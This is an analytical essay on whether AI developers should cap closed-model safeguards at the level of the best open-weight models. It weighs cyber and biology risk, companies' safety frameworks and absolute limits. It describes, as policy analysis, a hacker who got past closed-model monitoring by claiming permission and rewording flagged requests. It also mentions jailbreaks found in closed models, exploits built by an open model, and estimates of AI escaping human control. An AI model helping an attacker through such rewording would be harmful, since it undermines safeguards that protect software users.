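The safeguard blocks A attackers, a share c of whom would have succeeded with the closed model. A share s of the blocked attackers switches to an open model, and a share o of those who switch succeeds. The table shows four invented cases, each with A = 100 and c = 0.5.

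| Share who switch | Success rate with the open model | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 20% | 30 |
| 80% | 20% | 34 |

Uren's argument is fully right only in the first case. Whether real cases resemble it depends on cost, ease of use, reliability and monitoring.

**Cost.** Cost may even encourage attackers to switch to open models, which are often cheaper for the same work. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that weights are useless without computing power and a good set of tools, but attackers can rent the computing power.

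**Ease of use.** Uren describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. According to the security firm OALABS Research, which obtained his working files, the hacker often gave only vague instructions and left the model to work out the details. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. That is plausible for simple attacks, but Uren cites no test. A hacker who relies on the model for most of his skill would also notice a drop in its quality more than an expert would.

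**Reliability.** Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. A developer could say that open models "can do" the attack and stop restricting that capability. An attacker would then succeed in most attempts instead of about one in ten. The ceiling should therefore match the open model's success rate on a task, and a single success should not lift a restriction.

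Monitoring is, in principle, the clearest advantage of a closed service, but it did little in Uren's case. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker said he had permission to test the systems, reworded the flagged requests and got what he wanted.

Newer safeguards may be better. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed on protected Claude models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a skilled attacker would try more than simple techniques. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

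So a closed service still has an advantage, though a smaller one than its developers might like. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can repair the safeguard and close the accounts of people who used it. This suggests that when a developer raises the ceiling, it should keep monitoring the tasks it has just allowed. Monitoring need not block a defender's work, and it may expose an attacker who stayed with the closed service for convenience.

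Uren's alternative also works better in cyber than in biology, where the harm is harder to undo. Even if safeguards delayed misuse by only a few months, the delay would be worth more in biology.

### When the baseline itself is dangerous

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows what an accurate comparison with open models can justify. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarised the results on 30 October. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

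An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who visited the attacker's web page with one of those versions, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and no company hosting the model refused the work or stopped it.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more for the first exploit, though probably much less for later ones. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla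 has since fixed.

A strict excess-only rule would let a closed service build Firefox exploits for any customer, because a downloaded model can build the same ones. The comparison between the models would be accurate, but it would not make Firefox's 200 million users any safer. If the closed model were faster or more reliable, some attackers would do better with it.

A developer could reasonably refuse these requests from the general public but allow them for browser makers and vetted security teams, as long as vetting was quick and open to small teams.

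In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) is less worried by the result. He notes that a criminal with a browser exploit must still get people to visit the web page that hosts it, so the exploit is only one step in an attack. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of a change.

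A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed, including flaws in PHP and GitLab. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He also accepted that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry has to make in a hurry.

Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures is good evidence about the harm open models do. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and a disclosure means somebody reported a flaw, which often helps defenders. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the two critical PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, so those flaws don't show what criminals can do with open ones. Better evidence would be a count of successful attacks traced to particular models, compared with the number before GLM-5.3 came out. If the number barely changed, developers could safely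 base more of their cyber restrictions on a relative standard.

### What companies allow themselves to do

Some companies' safety frameworks already contain a relative standard. Williams and colleagues describe provisions that let a company reduce its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The versions in force in 2025 differed in how much they required before a company could do this.

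OpenAI's April 2025 framework had the most detailed conditions. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released such a system. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Under its policy that year, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its definition of the highest risk level, which applied if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, so an ability that people could get elsewhere might not count.

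Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was vaguer. It let the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors but didn't specify a method, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The paper also scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the amount of risk it would accept in terms outsiders could check. Companies revise these documents often, so a clause from 2025 may no longer apply.

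OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer means little if that developer has published weights with almost no working safeguards, because a company could then remove most of its own protections and still be the more careful of the two. The condition about overall risk is stronger because it requires the company to assess what the change would do in the world. It is also harder for outsiders to check, unless the company publishes its assessment.

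### Scaling the scrutiny of open releases

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed a relative standard for companies that publish weights. The effort spent on evaluating an open release would depend on how far the model is from the closed frontier.

| Release compared with the closed frontier | Proposed scrutiny |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
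| About equal | Standard evaluation methods and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

This would direct most effort to the releases most likely to add new dangers and spare small developers expensive tests. Z.ai, which co-wrote the proposal, would also benefit, since its models have usually trailed the best closed models and might often qualify for lighter scrutiny.

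The public cannot use everything the best closed models can do. GLM-5.3 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at building exploits, and Opus 4.8 was the most that Anthropic's public service offered for such requests. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore gave most people a large increase in their ability to build exploits. Comparing it only with Claude Mythos 5, which is well ahead of it, might suggest moderate scrutiny. An open model should be measured against what the public could already get, including earlier open models, and not against a closed model's full ability.

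Combining this proposal with excess-only safeguards could also create a loop. Suppose a closed model solves 62% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its safeguard limits the public to 48%, the level of the best open model. Another company then publishes a model that solves 55%. This model gets light scrutiny because it is seven points below the closed frontier, and the closed developer raises its ceiling to 55%. A new closed model then reaches 70%, an open one follows at 63%, and the ceiling rises again. The level available to the public has risen from 48% to 63% without anyone having to decide whether 63% is safe.

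Tse and colleagues reduce this danger by adding limits that don't depend on the comparison. Under their framework, developers suspend a release that crosses a "red line" for unacceptable harm in areas such as biology and cyber attack. They also advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increases call for a different threshold. They argue that the threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for an open model than for a closed one, because the open model's developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the weights.

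### Judging a level of ability by the total harm

Some arguments about open release don't compare models with each other. Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if no such weights were public and closed models had good safeguards.

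Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. The essay puts COVID-19 deaths at about 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate of 100,000 implies a chance of about 0.3%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack.

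Greenblatt still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let outside researchers study and modify powerful models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt expects both to reduce the chance of AI systems escaping human control, which the essay puts at roughly 30%. The conclusion depends heavily on that figure. Someone who thought loss of control was unlikely could accept the estimate of deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

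The size of the research benefit is also doubtful. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, publishing small models would bring most of the benefit with less danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

Because of the deaths, Greenblatt would not campaign for release. The essay also gives capability thresholds that stay the same when a competitor publishes a better model. Greenblatt thinks open release would probably become harmful overall once models could make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt is less sure about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but leans the same way.

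### Combining an absolute limit with a relative one

A developer can keep the benefits of an excess-only safeguard and still set a point beyond which the ceiling doesn't rise:

ceiling = the lower of the open frontier and the absolute limit

Suppose the absolute limit is 60% on the test tasks, and the open frontier rises from 48% to 55% and then to 70%. The ceiling is 48%, then 55%, but stops at 60%. From then on, the safeguard deliberately blocks capabilities that people can get by downloading an open model. The developer should say so, because the measured excess no longer justifies the restriction. The developer also needs evidence that the remaining block still prevents enough harm to justify the burden on legitimate users. In practice, the limit would apply to kinds of task, since a model could score 60% while solving the most dangerous items.

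Developers can combine this rule with others, each of which needs its own measurements.

| Rule | What it protects against | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit above the relative ceiling | An open release that makes a very dangerous ability public | The total harm the ability could do, compared with having no AI model |
| Second baseline with a fixed date | Small increases that add up unnoticed | The same tests against the technology of, say, 2023 |
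| Ceiling slightly below the open frontier | Attackers who do better with a convenient closed service | Success rates, cost per success and how many blocked users switch |
| Monitoring that continues when the ceiling rises | Mistakes in the comparison | How often monitoring catches disguised misuse |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that already contains the most dangerous models, and the second baseline could use this distinction. Reporting risk against both worlds would show how much a new model adds and how far the total has risen, which a single figure can't do. In biology, the right way to measure the total is a trial with an internet-only comparison group, like the one by Hong and colleagues.

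Other industries express absolute limits as probabilities of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability levels instead. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks with thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has adequate protections. Such a threshold is easier to test than a probability of harm, but someone still has to show why that level of capability would be intolerable.

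A rough estimate may be enough to apply an absolute limit if the danger is far above what society would accept. Setting a relative ceiling takes more precision, because a developer has to measure a gap of perhaps only a few points between two models. If a government decided to accept at most 1,000 expected deaths a year from one source, Greenblatt's estimate would be 100 times that limit. Even if Greenblatt had overstated the danger tenfold, the corrected estimate would still be ten times the limit. If the estimate were closer to the limit, an error of that size would change the decision.

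For known software flaws, the relative ceiling can decide most cases, because testers can measure the excess and defenders can repair their systems. Anthropic also bans help with ransomware and sabotage regardless of what other models can do, and this ban already works as an absolute limit. In biology, an absolute limit has to decide more cases until testers can measure the excess reliably.

An absolute limit also needs reviewing, because safeguards outside the model can change. Greenblatt thinks strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. If every supplier adopted such checks, a developer could raise its biology limit even if open models had not improved.
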